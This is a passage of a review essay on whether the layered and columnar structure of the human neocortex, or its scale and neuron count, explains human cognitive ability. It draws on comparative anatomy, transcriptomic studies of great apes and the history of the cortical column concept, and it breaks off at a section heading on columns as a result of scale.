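# Does the layered and columnar structure of the human neocortex, or its scale, explain human cognitive ability?

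## What would explain the human advantage?

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, and it takes part in perception, voluntary movement, memory and reasoning. Its nerve cells lie in six layers in most mammals, including mice and humans, so having six layers does not set humans apart. Humans don't have the largest brains either. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives the average human brain mass as 1,350 to 1,400 grams, compared with up to 6,000 for an elephant and up to 9,200 for a sperm whale. Yet only humans write, do algebra and improve on the inventions of earlier generations. Researchers have looked for the cause in the fine structure of the neocortex, the number of its cells and the properties of those cells. Some look mainly outside the brain, to culture and language.

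### The cortex and its cells

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It receives most of its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal down a single long fibre called the axon. The axon's endings meet other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the sending cell releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire.

Pyramidal cells, which excite the cells they contact, make up roughly 70 to 80 percent of the neurons in the cortex of placental mammals. Each has one prominent dendrite that rises from the cell body toward the brain's surface and shorter dendrites that spread out below. Thousands of tiny knobs on the dendrites, called spines, receive most of the excitatory input. Most of the remaining neurons are interneurons, which connect locally and usually inhibit their neighbours, controlling when and how strongly the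 pyramidal cells fire.

The human cortex covers both hemispheres of the brain and is mostly 2 to 4 millimetres thick. The thalamus, a paired mass of neurons near the centre of the brain, relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. A layer is a horizontal band of cortex that differs from the bands above and below in the size, shape or packing of its neurons. A cortical column is a vertical group of neurons, running through all the layers, that respond to similar inputs. The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle introduced the term in 1957.

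The layers have different connections. In many areas, signals from the thalamus arrive mainly in layer 4, the middle layer. Neurons in layers 2 and 3, the upper layers, send their axons mostly to other parts of the cortex, while many neurons in layers 5 and 6 send theirs out of the cortex to deeper structures and the spinal cord. The division into six layers is partly a convention. DeFelipe (2011), in *The Evolution of the Brain, the Human Nature of Cortical Circuits*, points out that the motor areas of many species have no layer 4, and that anatomists recognise more than six layers in the primary visual cortex of primates.

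### What the advantage consists of

In this debate, human cognitive superiority usually means abstract reasoning, language, planning for a distant future, and cumulative invention, in which each generation improves on what it inherited. Other animals show some degree of each. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed (2021) reviewed the evidence domain by domain and concluded that no single trait unique to humans accounts for the human advantage.

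Laland and Seed find that humans are unusually strong in many domains at once, and that each ability reinforces the others. Other animals show some of these abilities. In planning, for example, western scrub-jays stored more food in a room where they had learned that they would get no breakfast. Chimpanzees and crows can push food out of a tube while avoiding a trap, but most fail when the experimenter changes the apparatus so that the trap no longer has the same effect. Preschool children typically pass. The chimpanzee Washoe learned the meaning of more than 300 signs, but signing apes mostly produce combinations of one or two symbols, with little sign of grammar.

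How species rank also depends on the task. In 2007 a young, highly trained chimpanzee beat university students at remembering positions on a screen. When other experimenters later gave students equivalent training, the students did substantially better than the chimpanzee.

Monkeys still outperform humans on a different test. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019) taught people and monkeys to select two squares and then a triangle for a reward. Humans needed a median of 56 training trials, rhesus macaques 1,008 and capuchins 2,316. The experimenters then showed the triangle from the start on half the trials, so that going straight to it earned the reward. Both monkey species took this shortcut significantly more often than the humans did. The ranking of the three species therefore depends on whether they are compared on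 speed of learning or on readiness to drop a rule that has become inefficient.

For this reason many comparative psychologists distrust the word "intelligence". *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, a 2020 review, recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities, since no agreed scale of general intelligence exists for animals. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (2025) adds that living species do not form a ladder with primates at the top, because each has followed its own evolutionary path. These points mean that claims about brains and "intelligence" across species are only as reliable as the tests behind them, but they do not make the human advantage an illusion.

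### Humans among the mammals

Humans belong to the primates, the order of mammals that also includes lemurs, monkeys and other apes. They are great apes, along with chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Mice and rats are rodents, and dogs are carnivores. All of these are placental mammals, whose lineage split from that of marsupials about 147 to 160 million years ago.

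A difference between humans and mice may have arisen long before humans existed. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024) describes the gene *FOXP2*, which geneticists first identified in a family with an inherited speech and language disorder. The gene is active across layers 3 to 6 in human cortex, but only in layer 6 in non-primate mammals. Other primates share the human pattern, so the pattern alone cannot explain human language. Chimpanzees are therefore a stricter comparison than mice, although far more experiments use mice.

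Brain masses from Mahon's review show how loosely size follows the family tree.

| Animal | Group | Brain mass (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Rodents | 0.5 |
| Dog | Carnivores | 60 |
| Ox | Hoofed mammals | about 500 |
| Gorilla | Primates (great apes) | about 500 |
| Human | Primates (great apes) | 1,350–1,400 |
| Elephant | Elephants | up to 6,000 |
| Sperm whale | Whales and dolphins | up to 9,200 |

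Larger animals tend to have larger brains, and biologists describe how fast one quantity grows with another using the equation y = a × x^b, where b is the scaling exponent. Doubling x doubles y if b is 1, and less than doubles it if b is smaller. For example, if brain mass scales with body mass with an exponent of 0.75, an animal 16 times as heavy as a cat should have a brain 8 times as heavy as a cat's, because 16^0.75 = 8. Its brain would then make up half as large a share of its body mass as a cat's does.

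Published values of b for brain and body run from about 0.55 to 0.8. The same animal should have a brain 4.6 times the size of the cat's if b is 0.55, and 9.2 times if b is 0.8. The choice of b therefore affects the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Raising b from 0.55 to 0.8 halves this animal's quotient. Humans have the highest quotient among mammals, at 6 to 7 in Mahon's figures and above 7 in DeFelipe's. But capuchin monkeys score 2.4 to 4.8 and chimpanzees 2.2 to 2.5, even though most researchers consider chimpanzees more capable.

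Across mammals, the cortex grows faster than the rest of the brain, with a scaling exponent above 1, so any large brain should consist mostly of cortex. Cortex makes up over 80 percent of human brain mass, against around 20 percent in shrews and rodents. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, a 2018 review, treats the usual interpretation of this difference as a textbook case of "human exceptionalism".

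### Four candidate explanations

Some explanations attribute the human advantage to distinctive layers or columns. They draw on the work of Mountcastle and the physiologist John Eccles, who saw column-like modules as a basic principle of cortical function, important for perception, memory and thought. But the modular view does not require a special human module. Lancaster judges that the layering in humans is the same as in other great apes and suggests that the number of modules grew, which would explain the advantage by the scale of the cortex rather than its design.

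The simplest scale argument is that humans have **more neurons**. Its best-known advocate is the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 paper from her group, the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and stands out for having more neurons than any of them. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) make a psychological version of the argument in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that humans store and pass on more information per unit of time in every domain, and that the number and density of cortical neurons are the likely physical basis. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human thought to a single special adaptation such as grammar or mind-reading.

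Others hold that **changed cells or wiring** explain the human advantage. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal wrote in 1917 that a merely quantitative gap between human and animal brains had seemed to him "unlikely and even a little offensive to human dignity", and that he had used the microscope to look for neurons unique to humans. DeFelipe defends a milder version, that both the brain's growth and specialised circuits mattered. His evidence includes the finding that pyramidal cells in the human prefrontal cortex, a region linked to planning, have 72 percent more spines than those of macaques.

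Recent reviews make the same case by arguing against size. *Of mice and men* (2025) looks to the architecture of dendrites for an explanation because elephants and whales have large brains without human abilities. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026) notes that humans do not rank first in absolute brain size, brain size relative to the body or cortical folding. These are good objections to explanations based on brain mass, but weaker ones to explanations based on neuron number, since a heavier brain can have fewer cortical neurons.

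The remaining candidate is **culture and language**. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, a leading proponent, argues that human brilliance comes more from sharing information in communities and across generations than from individual brainpower (summarised in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, 2023). The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Michael Tomasello and the biologist Kevin Laland also give culture a central place, though they differ on how much of the ability to learn from others is inborn. One argument for the view is that lost European explorers died in places where local people lived well on know-how passed down through generations. On most such accounts, individual humans differ from other animals mainly in degree, and culture turns that into a difference in kind (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

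Few people hold only one of these views. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (2025) describes the standard account as combining more neurons with a more complex arrangement of them, and Segev (2025), in *What makes us human*, attributes human distinctiveness to cortical microcircuits and culture acting together. The dispute is mainly about which factor matters most.

### Three checks on any candidate

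A feature that all mammals share cannot by itself explain a cognitive difference between humans and other mammals. Mice have six cortical layers but no language, so six layers are not enough for language. Layering may still be necessary. Lancaster suggests that it lets the same pattern of connections repeat in columns across the whole cortical sheet. If so, a larger sheet gives more processing, and the relevant difference between humans and other mammals would be the size of the sheet.

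Claims that a feature is unique to humans have also often been wrong. Anatomists once proposed that von Economo neurons, which are large spindle-shaped cells, existed only in humans, but researchers later found them in other mammals. As of Lancaster's 2024 review, researchers had compared the "rosehip" neuron, an inhibitory cell type first identified in human cortex, only with mouse cells, so they did not yet know whether other primates have it.

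The feature should also vary with ability across species, because humans are extreme in so many ways that almost any trait in which they lead will seem to fit. Brain mass is a poor predictor of ability by this test. Gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 grams but behave very differently, while crows and their relatives behave in sophisticated ways with brains of 6 to 15 grams. Passing the test is limited evidence, because many features rise together. In primates, innovation, social learning and tool use all correlate with brain size, but correlation alone is not enough to identify which of them drives the others.

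Differences between people are a separate matter. DeFelipe recounts the case of Daniel Lyons, a man of normal intelligence who died in 1907 with a brain of 680 grams, about half the usual mass. The case counts against any simple rule that brain mass fixes ability. It is weaker evidence about differences between species, and Cantlon and Piantadosi expressly limit their theory to those.

Finally, an explanation should show how the feature could produce the ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory gives an unusually clear example. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal must hold at least four items in memory. An animal that can hold only three will never recognise it, however long it trains, so a small increase in capacity may make a new kind of problem solvable.

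Showing that evolution worked this way is much harder. Lancaster describes the move from correlation to causation as the field's main challenge, since nobody can alter a human brain's development to see how it affects the person's thinking. Biologists can now change single genes in organoids, small pieces of developing brain tissue grown from stem cells, and watch the effect on the number and shape of neurons. But organoids do not talk or plan, so linking neurons to ability still depends on comparing species and on models of how memory and learning work.

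## Are the six layers of the cortex different in humans?

The layers of the human cortex differ clearly from those of a mouse, but hardly at all from those of a chimpanzee or gorilla. Layers 2 and 3 hold up to twice as large a share of the neurons in humans as in mice, and the cells in those layers connect different parts of the cortex. Whether this difference helps explain human cognition depends on what the layers do and when the difference arose.

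### How a signal moves through the layers

When light reaches the eye, signals travel along nerve fibres to the thalamus and from there to the primary visual cortex. Bhagwandin, Molnár and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Core Thalamocortical Axons Terminate in Mammalian Neocortex*, describe the standard account of what happens next, which has four steps:

1. Axons from the thalamus excite neurons in layer 4 and in the inner part of layer 3.
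2. These neurons excite others in layers 2 and 3.
3. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 send signals to other cortical areas and down to layers 5 and 6.
4. Neurons in layers 5 and 6 carry the result to other parts of the brain and to the spinal cord.

Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin, who studied the visual cortex of cats, argued that a circuit of this kind recurs throughout the neocortex. They called it the canonical microcircuit. If they are right, cortical areas differ mainly in where their inputs come from and where their outputs go.

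Layers 3 and 4 probably process the same input in different ways. A single axon from the thalamus can branch over more than half a millimetre of cortex, so neighbouring neurons receive overlapping signals. Layer 4 neurons have short dendrites, and each responds to a small part of the visual field or the skin. Bhagwandin and colleagues suggest that layer 4 separates the overlapping signals into their components, and that the larger cells of layer 3 combine input from a wider region and encode its timing.

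The four steps are a simplification. A second set of thalamic axons ends mostly in layers 1 and 2 and regulates how aroused the cortex is. Layer 6 also receives some direct input from the thalamus. Although layers 2 and 3 are the main source of connections between cortical areas, much of their output is local. According to *Neocortical calretinin neurons in primates* (Džaja, Hladnik and colleagues, 2014), large layer 3 pyramidal cells in the primate prefrontal cortex make about 80 percent of their synapses through side branches that reach only a few millimetres.

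### Cortex without a clear layer 4

The standard circuit describes cortex poorly where layer 4 is hard to find. To see where thalamic axons end in such areas, Bhagwandin and colleagues stained cortex from 31 mammal species for a protein concentrated in the endings of those axons. The endings were arranged in several ways.

| Cortex | Layer 4 | Where thalamic axons end most densely |
|---|---|---|
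| Visual region of pigs, giraffes, camels, hedgehogs and fruit bats; touch area of primates | Present | Layer 4, inner layer 3 and, less densely, layer 6 |
| Visual region of microbats and the greater forest shrew | Present | The same layers, plus layers 1 and 2 |
| Primary visual cortex of primates | Divided into sublayers | Layer 4, part of layer 3, and layer 6 |
| Primary motor cortex of primates | Not distinct | All of layer 3 and, less densely, layer 6 |
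| Visual region of elephants; visual and hearing regions of minke whales, porpoises and hippopotamuses | Not distinct | Inner layer 3, then outer layer 3 |

Anatomists disagree about whether layer 4 is missing from motor cortex. It is prominent during development and fades in the first months after birth, and some researchers have reported it in the motor cortex of adult rats and primates. Bhagwandin and colleagues therefore describe it as indistinct or perhaps absent. Other researchers have found circuits in motor cortex that do a similar job to layer 4, so the canonical microcircuit may still be present there in modified form.

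Whales and dolphins depart furthest from the standard plan. Their cortex is thin for such large brains, with a thick layer 1, a dense layer 2 and no distinct layer 4 anywhere. The porpoise and whale staining showed few endings in layers 1 and 2 and many in layer 3, which counts against an older proposal that thalamic input goes to layers 1 and 2 instead of layer 4. Graïc, Corain and colleagues (2024) also concluded that thalamic input reaches the upper layers in the auditory cortex of bottlenose dolphins, but this is compatible with input to either layers 1 and 2 or layer 3.

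Dolphins can recognise themselves in a mirror without a distinct layer 4, so mammals don't need one for every ability that people regard as advanced. Some theorists argue that extra layers add cognitive capacity to a network, which would seem to put whales and elephants at a disadvantage. Bhagwandin and colleagues reply that other brain regions may separate the signals before they reach the cortex, but this is speculative, since nobody has shown where the separation happens in these animals. The staining evidence is also limited, because the team examined two animals per species and judged density by eye, and one of their other stains in the elephant could indicate a hidden layer 4.

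Primates, by contrast, have elaborated layer 4. In their primary visual cortex, one sublayer receives signals about motion and another about fine detail and the difference between red and green. Keeping these signals apart may help primates pick out ripe fruit and move quickly through trees. Primates also have a clear layer 4 in parts of the prefrontal cortex that have no obvious counterpart in mice and rats. Both features may help explain what primates can do and rodents can't, but neither is special to humans. Lemurs, squirrel monkeys, vervet monkeys and baboons all have the subdivided visual layer, and macaques have the prefrontal layer 4.

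### Thicker upper layers in primates

Cortical thickness varies much less than brain size across mammals. DeFelipe gives 0.4 millimetres for the pygmy shrew, one of the smallest mammals, and less than 2 millimetres for much of the cortex of whales. Human motor cortex can reach 4.5 millimetres, although human cortex may be only 1 millimetre thick at the bottom of a fold.

The division of that thickness among the layers differs more sharply. According to Džaja and colleagues, layers 2 and 3 together are about twice as thick as layers 5 and 6 in an association area of the human frontal lobe. In mice, layers 2 and 3 are less than half as thick as layers 5 and 6.

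The primary visual cortex shows the same trend. Lancaster reports that it is about 2.5 times as thick in primates as in mice, while its upper layers are more than 4 times as thick. The upper layers' share of the cortex's thickness must then be at least 1.6 times as large in primates (4 divided by 2.5).

Thickness is an imperfect guide to the number of cells, because neurons may be packed more densely in one layer or species than in another, but neuron counts show a similar gap. Džaja and colleagues report that layers 2 and 3 hold 44 percent of the neurons in part of the human temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, compared with 22 percent in mice. They assume that the share is above 50 percent in the human association areas where layer 3 is most developed. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux (2023), in *Developmental mechanisms underlying the evolution of human cortical circuits*, count only pyramidal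 cells and estimate that those in the upper layers make up more than 40 percent of all cortical neurons in humans and around 25 percent in mice.

The way the cortex develops helps explain why these proportions can change. Stem cells in the embryo produce the neurons of the deep layers first and those of the upper layers last. Lancaster explains that primates have many more of one type of intermediate cell, which multiplies before turning into neurons. These cells are most active late in the process, so they add mainly to the upper layers.

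Smaller shifts in timing can also change the proportions. Rats and mice are close relatives, yet their layers differ in relative thickness. Researchers traced this to how fast the stem cells age, according to Neuroscience News' *Progenitor Cell Aging Rates Dictate Brain Layer Proportions*. When a particular chemical signal lasts longer, the stem cells make deep-layer neurons for longer. A difference in layer proportions between two species therefore doesn't, by itself, indicate a major difference in ability.

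### Why the upper layers might matter

A larger share of neurons in the upper layers means that more of the cortex's neurons can link cortical areas. The number of areas has also grown. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux estimate that mice have about 20. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) cites recent maps with 129 areas in macaques and more than 180 per hemisphere in humans.

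The number of possible links between areas rises much faster than the number of areas. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n areas, so 20 areas have 190 pairs, 129 have 8,256 and 180 have 16,110. These numbers are only illustrative, because real brains connect only some of the pairs and researchers divide the cortex differently in different species. Still, they suggest why a brain with many areas might need more neurons devoted to connecting them. They also suggest that much of the increase in possible links came before humans and macaques diverged.

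There is some direct evidence that upper-layer neurons matter for thinking. Džaja and colleagues cite experiments on rhesus monkeys in which large layer 3 pyramidal cells were central to the circuits behind working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. They also cite studies of psychiatric disorders in which selective changes to these cells accompanied a decline in higher cognitive functions. In people, measures of intelligence correlate with the thickness of the upper layers. These findings show that the upper layers contribute to cognition, but not that the expansion of these layers produced the human advantage, since working memory in monkeys also depends on layer 3.

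Changeux and colleagues hypothesise that a larger brain, built on the common primate plan, brought more neurons, more areas and more specialised connections. They propose that these changes combined with expanded upper layers, a long childhood and constant interaction with a social and cultural environment to make language and other human abilities possible. They also argue that human cortical connections have shifted from the lower to the upper layers.

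Changeux and colleagues call this a working hypothesis and acknowledge that much of what is known about human connections comes from brain scans or extrapolation from animal data. Upper-layer expansion plays only a supporting role in the hypothesis. Most of the changes on their list would follow from having a larger brain.

### Humans compared with other great apes

The most thorough comparison so far of the cortical layers in humans and other great apes is *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (Jorstad, Song and colleagues, 2023). It compares seven humans, seven chimpanzees, four gorillas, three rhesus macaques and three marmosets (small South American monkeys). The lineages of these five species separated over about 38 million years.

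Jorstad and colleagues studied the middle temporal gyrus, a strip of association cortex on the side of the brain that helps people understand language. It is larger in humans than in chimpanzees and has more connections to other language areas, so it is a reasonable place to look for clear differences in the layers related to human cognitive ability.

The team extracted more than 570,000 cell nuclei from tissue taken after death. They measured which genes were active in each nucleus by sequencing its RNA, the molecule that cells make when they read a gene. Neurons of the same type have similar patterns of gene activity, so a computer can sort the nuclei into types without anyone judging the cells' shapes. For the three great apes, the team also cut some of the tissue into separate layers before extracting the nuclei, which showed where each type is located.

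They found 57 cell types that all five species share. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had these types in nearly identical proportions and positions across the layers. Marmosets differed most, with up to five times the human proportion of three groups of neurons. Two of these groups are excitatory neurons in the deep layers, and the third is a kind of interneuron.

Most importantly, the main excitatory neurons of layers 2 and 3 made up a similar share of excitatory neurons in all five species. This is surprising even for the monkeys, because earlier work on the primary motor cortex found a share 50 percent larger in humans than in marmosets. Upper-layer expansion among primates therefore seems to differ between cortical areas.

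When Jorstad and colleagues sorted each species' nuclei separately and more finely, they found 151 groups in humans, 116 in gorillas and 109 in chimpanzees. They caution that the difference could come from the method rather than from a more diverse human cortex, since they sampled more human tissue from layer 5 and the quality of the genetic reference data varies between species.

The study also covers only one area, and its small number of animals makes modest differences easy to miss. It measures the proportions of cell types, so it can't show how thick the layers are, how many neurons they contain, or which neurons connect to which. Two circuits with the same cell types could be wired differently.

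Lancaster relies on these data when she concludes that layering is unchanged in humans. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux, writing a few months before the study appeared, described the larger upper-layer share as a key human feature and gave great apes a value between those of mice and humans. They may disagree partly because Vanderhaeghen and Polleux give a share of all cortical neurons, while Jorstad and colleagues give a share of excitatory neurons in one area. Jorstad and colleagues' evidence is stronger for comparing humans with other apes because they applied one method to every species. Their result may not hold in other areas, such as the prefrontal cortex.

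Even if Vanderhaeghen and Polleux are right, layer proportions explain only a small part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux put the number of cortical neurons at 16 billion in humans and 6 billion in chimpanzees. Suppose that upper-layer pyramidal cells make up 40 percent of these neurons in humans and 32.5 percent in chimpanzees, halfway between the human and mouse figures. Humans would then have 6.4 billion of these cells and chimpanzees just under 2 billion, a ratio of about 3.3, compared with about 2.7 for all cortical neurons.

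That ratio is the product of two factors, 2.7 from the larger total number of neurons and 1.2 from the larger upper-layer share. If the shares are equal, as in the middle temporal gyrus, the whole difference comes from the total. Even with Lancaster's lower estimate, that humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, the total would still be the larger factor.

It isn't clear that the upper-layer share is higher in humans, and nobody has shown that a shift of this size would have a large effect. The layering explanation could still hold if proportions matter in their own right. A higher upper-layer share changes the balance in each patch of cortex between neurons that link cortical areas and neurons that send signals out of the cortex, which extra tissue of the same kind would not do. Small changes can have large effects, as in Cantlon and Piantadosi's example of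 an animal whose memory is one item too short to recognise a pattern.

Work on development also fits the view that humans have more cortex with the same layers. Lancaster describes experiments on organoids grown from human, chimpanzee and gorilla cells, in which the earliest human stem cells took longer to switch from only multiplying to producing neurons. This delay gives humans a larger starting pool of stem cells, which should make the cortical sheet wider but not thicker. A separate, late burst of multiplication enlarges the upper layers, and it also occurs in other primates.

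Jorstad and colleagues found differences between humans and other apes in gene activity rather than in the number or position of cells. Chimpanzee neurons resembled gorilla neurons more than they resembled human neurons, even though chimpanzees are more closely related to humans. This suggests that gene activity in neurons changed faster in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Many of the affected genes help to build synapses or pass signals across them, so human neurons may form different connections even though they occupy the same layers as in other apes.

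Some of these changes may be side effects of having a larger brain. Jorstad and colleagues note that the number of synapses per neuron rises predictably with brain size among primates. They recommend studying large-brained mammals other than primates to separate the effects of size from changes that specifically support abilities such as language.

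## What are cortical columns, and what do they do?

Neuroscientists use the word "column" for several vertical structures in the cortex, and the widest are more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. Some mammals have clear columns in the visual cortex while others with good eyesight have none there, so it is hard to say what columns do. Humans share the best-known kinds with other primates. The main candidate for a distinctively human feature is the spacing of minicolumns, narrow strings of neurons that are farther apart in some parts of the human cortex than in the same parts of the ape cortex.

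### Mountcastle's recordings

In the 1950s most anatomists thought of the cortex in terms of its horizontal layers, which show up clearly in stained tissue. Mountcastle found evidence for a vertical arrangement by making electrical recordings. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how his group lowered a fine electrode into the part of an anaesthetised cat's cortex that receives signals from the skin and joints. A liquid-filled chamber over the opening in the skull damped the brain's pulsing, so the group could record from single neurons for hours.

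Mountcastle sorted the neurons by the kind of stimulus that made them fire. Some responded to bending the cat's hairs, and others to pressure on the skin, rotation of a joint or stimulation of deeper tissue. When the electrode went straight down, the neurons along its path usually responded to the same kind of stimulus on nearly the same patch of the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the patch shifted gradually. A vertical path would stay inside one column and a slanted path would cross several, so Mountcastle used the shifts to estimate that a column was at most 0.5 millimetres wide.

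The idea met so much scepticism that some of Mountcastle's co-workers asked him to leave their names off the 1957 paper. One difficulty was that the group could not find the electrode's track in most of the brain slices. Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell later repeated the recordings in macaques and found that the preferred kind of touch changed about every 0.5 millimetres in one region, but the slices showed no anatomical border where it changed.

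### Columns in the visual cortex

The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found a different kind of column in the primary visual cortex. In 1958 they spent hours showing spots to a cat, but its neurons responded little. Then one cell "went off like a machine gun" as they slid a glass slide into their instrument. The edge of the slide had cast a thin moving shadow on the cat's eye. They later showed that many neurons in this area respond best to a line or edge at a particular angle, a property called orientation selectivity.

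Neurons along a vertical path usually preferred the same angle. On a long slanted path through a monkey's cortex, the preferred angle changed by about 10 degrees every 0.025 to 0.03 millimetres. At that rate, about half a millimetre of cortex covers all 180 degrees.

Hubel and Wiesel also found that neurons differ in which eye drives them more strongly. To see how the two eyes' inputs reach the cortex, they destroyed a layer of the thalamus that carries signals from one eye and stained the dying axon endings in layer 4. The endings formed stripes 0.25 to 0.5 millimetres wide, separated by stripes that had none. The stripes are called ocular dominance columns, although they are shaped more like curving slabs than pillars.

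Hubel and Wiesel combined the two patterns in the idea of a hypercolumn, a block of cortex with a full set of angles for both eyes. Each block would contain the neurons needed to analyse one small part of the visual field. They argued that this arrangement saves wiring, because neurons that exchange signals can use shorter connections if they lie close together. They shared the Nobel Prize in 1981.

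Their own data did not fully fit the scheme. In one recording they counted 22 shifts in angle across 32 visible rows of cells, so the functional steps did not match the anatomy. They conceded that they might have to broaden the definition of a column or accept that the orientation system was not strictly columnar.

### Several structures under one name

Mountcastle later looked for a smaller unit that anatomists could see, and proposed the minicolumn, a vertical string of neurons that, in his account, connect more strongly with one another than with neurons to the side. He also counted rodent barrels as columns. A barrel is a cluster of neurons that respond to the same whisker, and a wall with few cell bodies surrounds it. Barrels are the clearest example of a column with an anatomical border, but they are confined to layer 4, and primates and carnivores don't have them.

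Researchers use the word "column" for different things, which causes confusion. In *The Neocortical Column*, DeFelipe, Markram and Rockland (2012) complain that the term is used "freely and promiscuously". The main kinds of column differ greatly in size.

| Structure | What its neurons have in common | Width (millimetres) | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minicolumn | Position in one vertical string | 0.03–0.08 | 80–100 |
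| Orientation column | Preferred angle | About 0.1 in cats | Varies with shape |
| Ocular dominance column | Preferred eye | 0.25–0.5 | Varies with length of stripe |
| Mountcastle's column | Kind of touch and patch of the body | Up to 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Hypercolumn | Full set of angles for both eyes | 1–2 | 100,000–400,000 |

The cat figure comes from da Costa and Martin (2010). The last two neuron numbers are based on an assumed density of 100,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex, which Wallace, Zobay and colleagues (2022) cite for human primary visual cortex in *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*. At that density, a cylinder 0.5 millimetres wide, which covers about 0.2 square millimetres, contains about 20,000 neurons. Researchers dispute whether this density is constant across areas and species.

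Estimates of how many columns a brain contains can be just as loose. Mountcastle suggested that the human cortex might have as many as 600 million minicolumns. At 80 to 100 neurons each, that many minicolumns would contain 48 to 60 billion neurons, at least three times the 16 billion that Vanderhaeghen and Polleux give for the whole human cortex.

Minicolumns also turned out to lack clear borders. Haueis's *The Death of the Cortical Column* cites da Costa and Martin's finding that 92 percent of the synapses within a minicolumn of cat cortex come from neurons more than 0.1 millimetres away. In the monkey visual cortex, dendrites extend across several minicolumns. A minicolumn that receives most of its input from outside is unlikely to work as an independent processor.

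### Do columns have a function?

In 2005, the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". They pointed to ambiguities in the concept, conflicting evidence and differences between species. As *On the dynamics of cortical development* summarises the argument, species with little columnar order have no apparent deficit in vision, which suggests that columns are not essential to it.

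Adams and Horton found that some squirrel monkeys, a small South American species, have ocular dominance columns like a macaque's, while others have none. In one animal, part of the primary visual cortex had clear columns and the rest had none. Adams and Horton (2006) recorded from single neurons in nine squirrel monkeys and found that cells can respond to one eye alone even without such columns (*Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*).

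Ocular dominance columns are probably not necessary for stereoscopic vision, the perception of depth from small differences between the two eyes' images, because earlier recordings suggested that neurons in the squirrel monkey's visual cortex can support it. Still, the absence of a known deficit is weaker evidence than a test would be, and a small loss of precision could go unnoticed in an animal that otherwise sees well.

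Newer methods have confirmed that some squirrel monkeys lack ocular dominance columns. In *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2021) removed one eye from three monkeys and injected a nerve toxin into one eye of two others. They then stained the cortex for an enzyme that reflects long-term activity and for genes that switch on when neurons fire. The columns should have appeared as alternating light and dark stripes, but layer 4 was uniform in all five animals. The two toxin cases are less convincing because even the thalamus showed no difference between the eyes, so the toxin may not have completely silenced the injected eye.

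Researchers have used the same kind of method to find columns in species that seemed to lack them. They had disagreed about whether adult marmosets have ocular dominance columns, and an earlier study had found them in only two of four animals. *Monocular inhibition reveals temporal and spatial changes in gene expression* reports clear columns in all 11 adults examined.

In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) imaged the activity of thousands of neurons in each of nine mice. They found clusters, on average 0.16 millimetres across, in which many neurons responded more strongly to the eye on their own side of the head. The clusters extended from layer 4 into the layers above and below, although the pattern was stronger in some mice than in others.

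These findings weaken any claim that a species has no columnar order. They do not show that columns are necessary, because the squirrel monkey result has held up under the better methods. Tree shrews, small mammals related to primates, separate the inputs from the two eyes into layers rather than columns, so the cortex can keep the signals apart in more than one way.

Horton and Adams's comparison tests whether columns improve what an animal can do, so it cannot rule out that columns save wiring. Two monkeys might do equally well on a vision test even if one had slightly shorter connections between its neurons. If columns only save wiring, they would help make a large cortex feasible without adding any ability of their own.

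### How column researchers replied

Kathleen Rockland, an anatomist and one of the editors of *The Neocortical Column*, responded by proposing a looser idea of the column. According to DeFelipe and colleagues, Rockland argues that columns are not solid structures, that different sets of them interlock, and that each belongs to a widespread brain network. Rockland also accepts that the cortex can do without columns and notes that similar modules occur outside the cortex.

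Haueis, a philosopher of science, defends the term "column" but rejects the view that columns are the cortex's basic building block. On that view, every column has sharp borders, contains neurons that respond alike, and does the same computation wherever it occurs. Haueis gives evidence against each part. For example, neurons in the same column of the primary auditory cortex can combine sounds from the two ears in different ways. In an area of monkey visual cortex that responds to motion, the arrangement of neurons' preferred directions ranges from perfectly ordered to chaotic.

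Haueis concludes that "column" refers to several kinds of structure, each useful for describing some areas. He recommends "conceptual retirement" for the concept, meaning that researchers could still learn from work on columns but would stop expecting to find the universal unit of cortex. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the concept is useless, but it means giving up Mountcastle and Eccles's idea of one repeated module, the claim that would matter most for explaining human thought.

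Other researchers still treat columns as processing units. *Columnar connectome* argues that a column's tens of thousands of neurons need not be identical, because a single stimulus can drive them together and produce a coherent response. Much of its evidence comes from monkey visual cortex, where columns are clearest. Barbas, Zikopoulos and John (2022), in *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*, also keep the idea of vertical modules, but argue that the classical concept needs revision because the layers vary systematically across the cortex.

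### Columns as a result of scale

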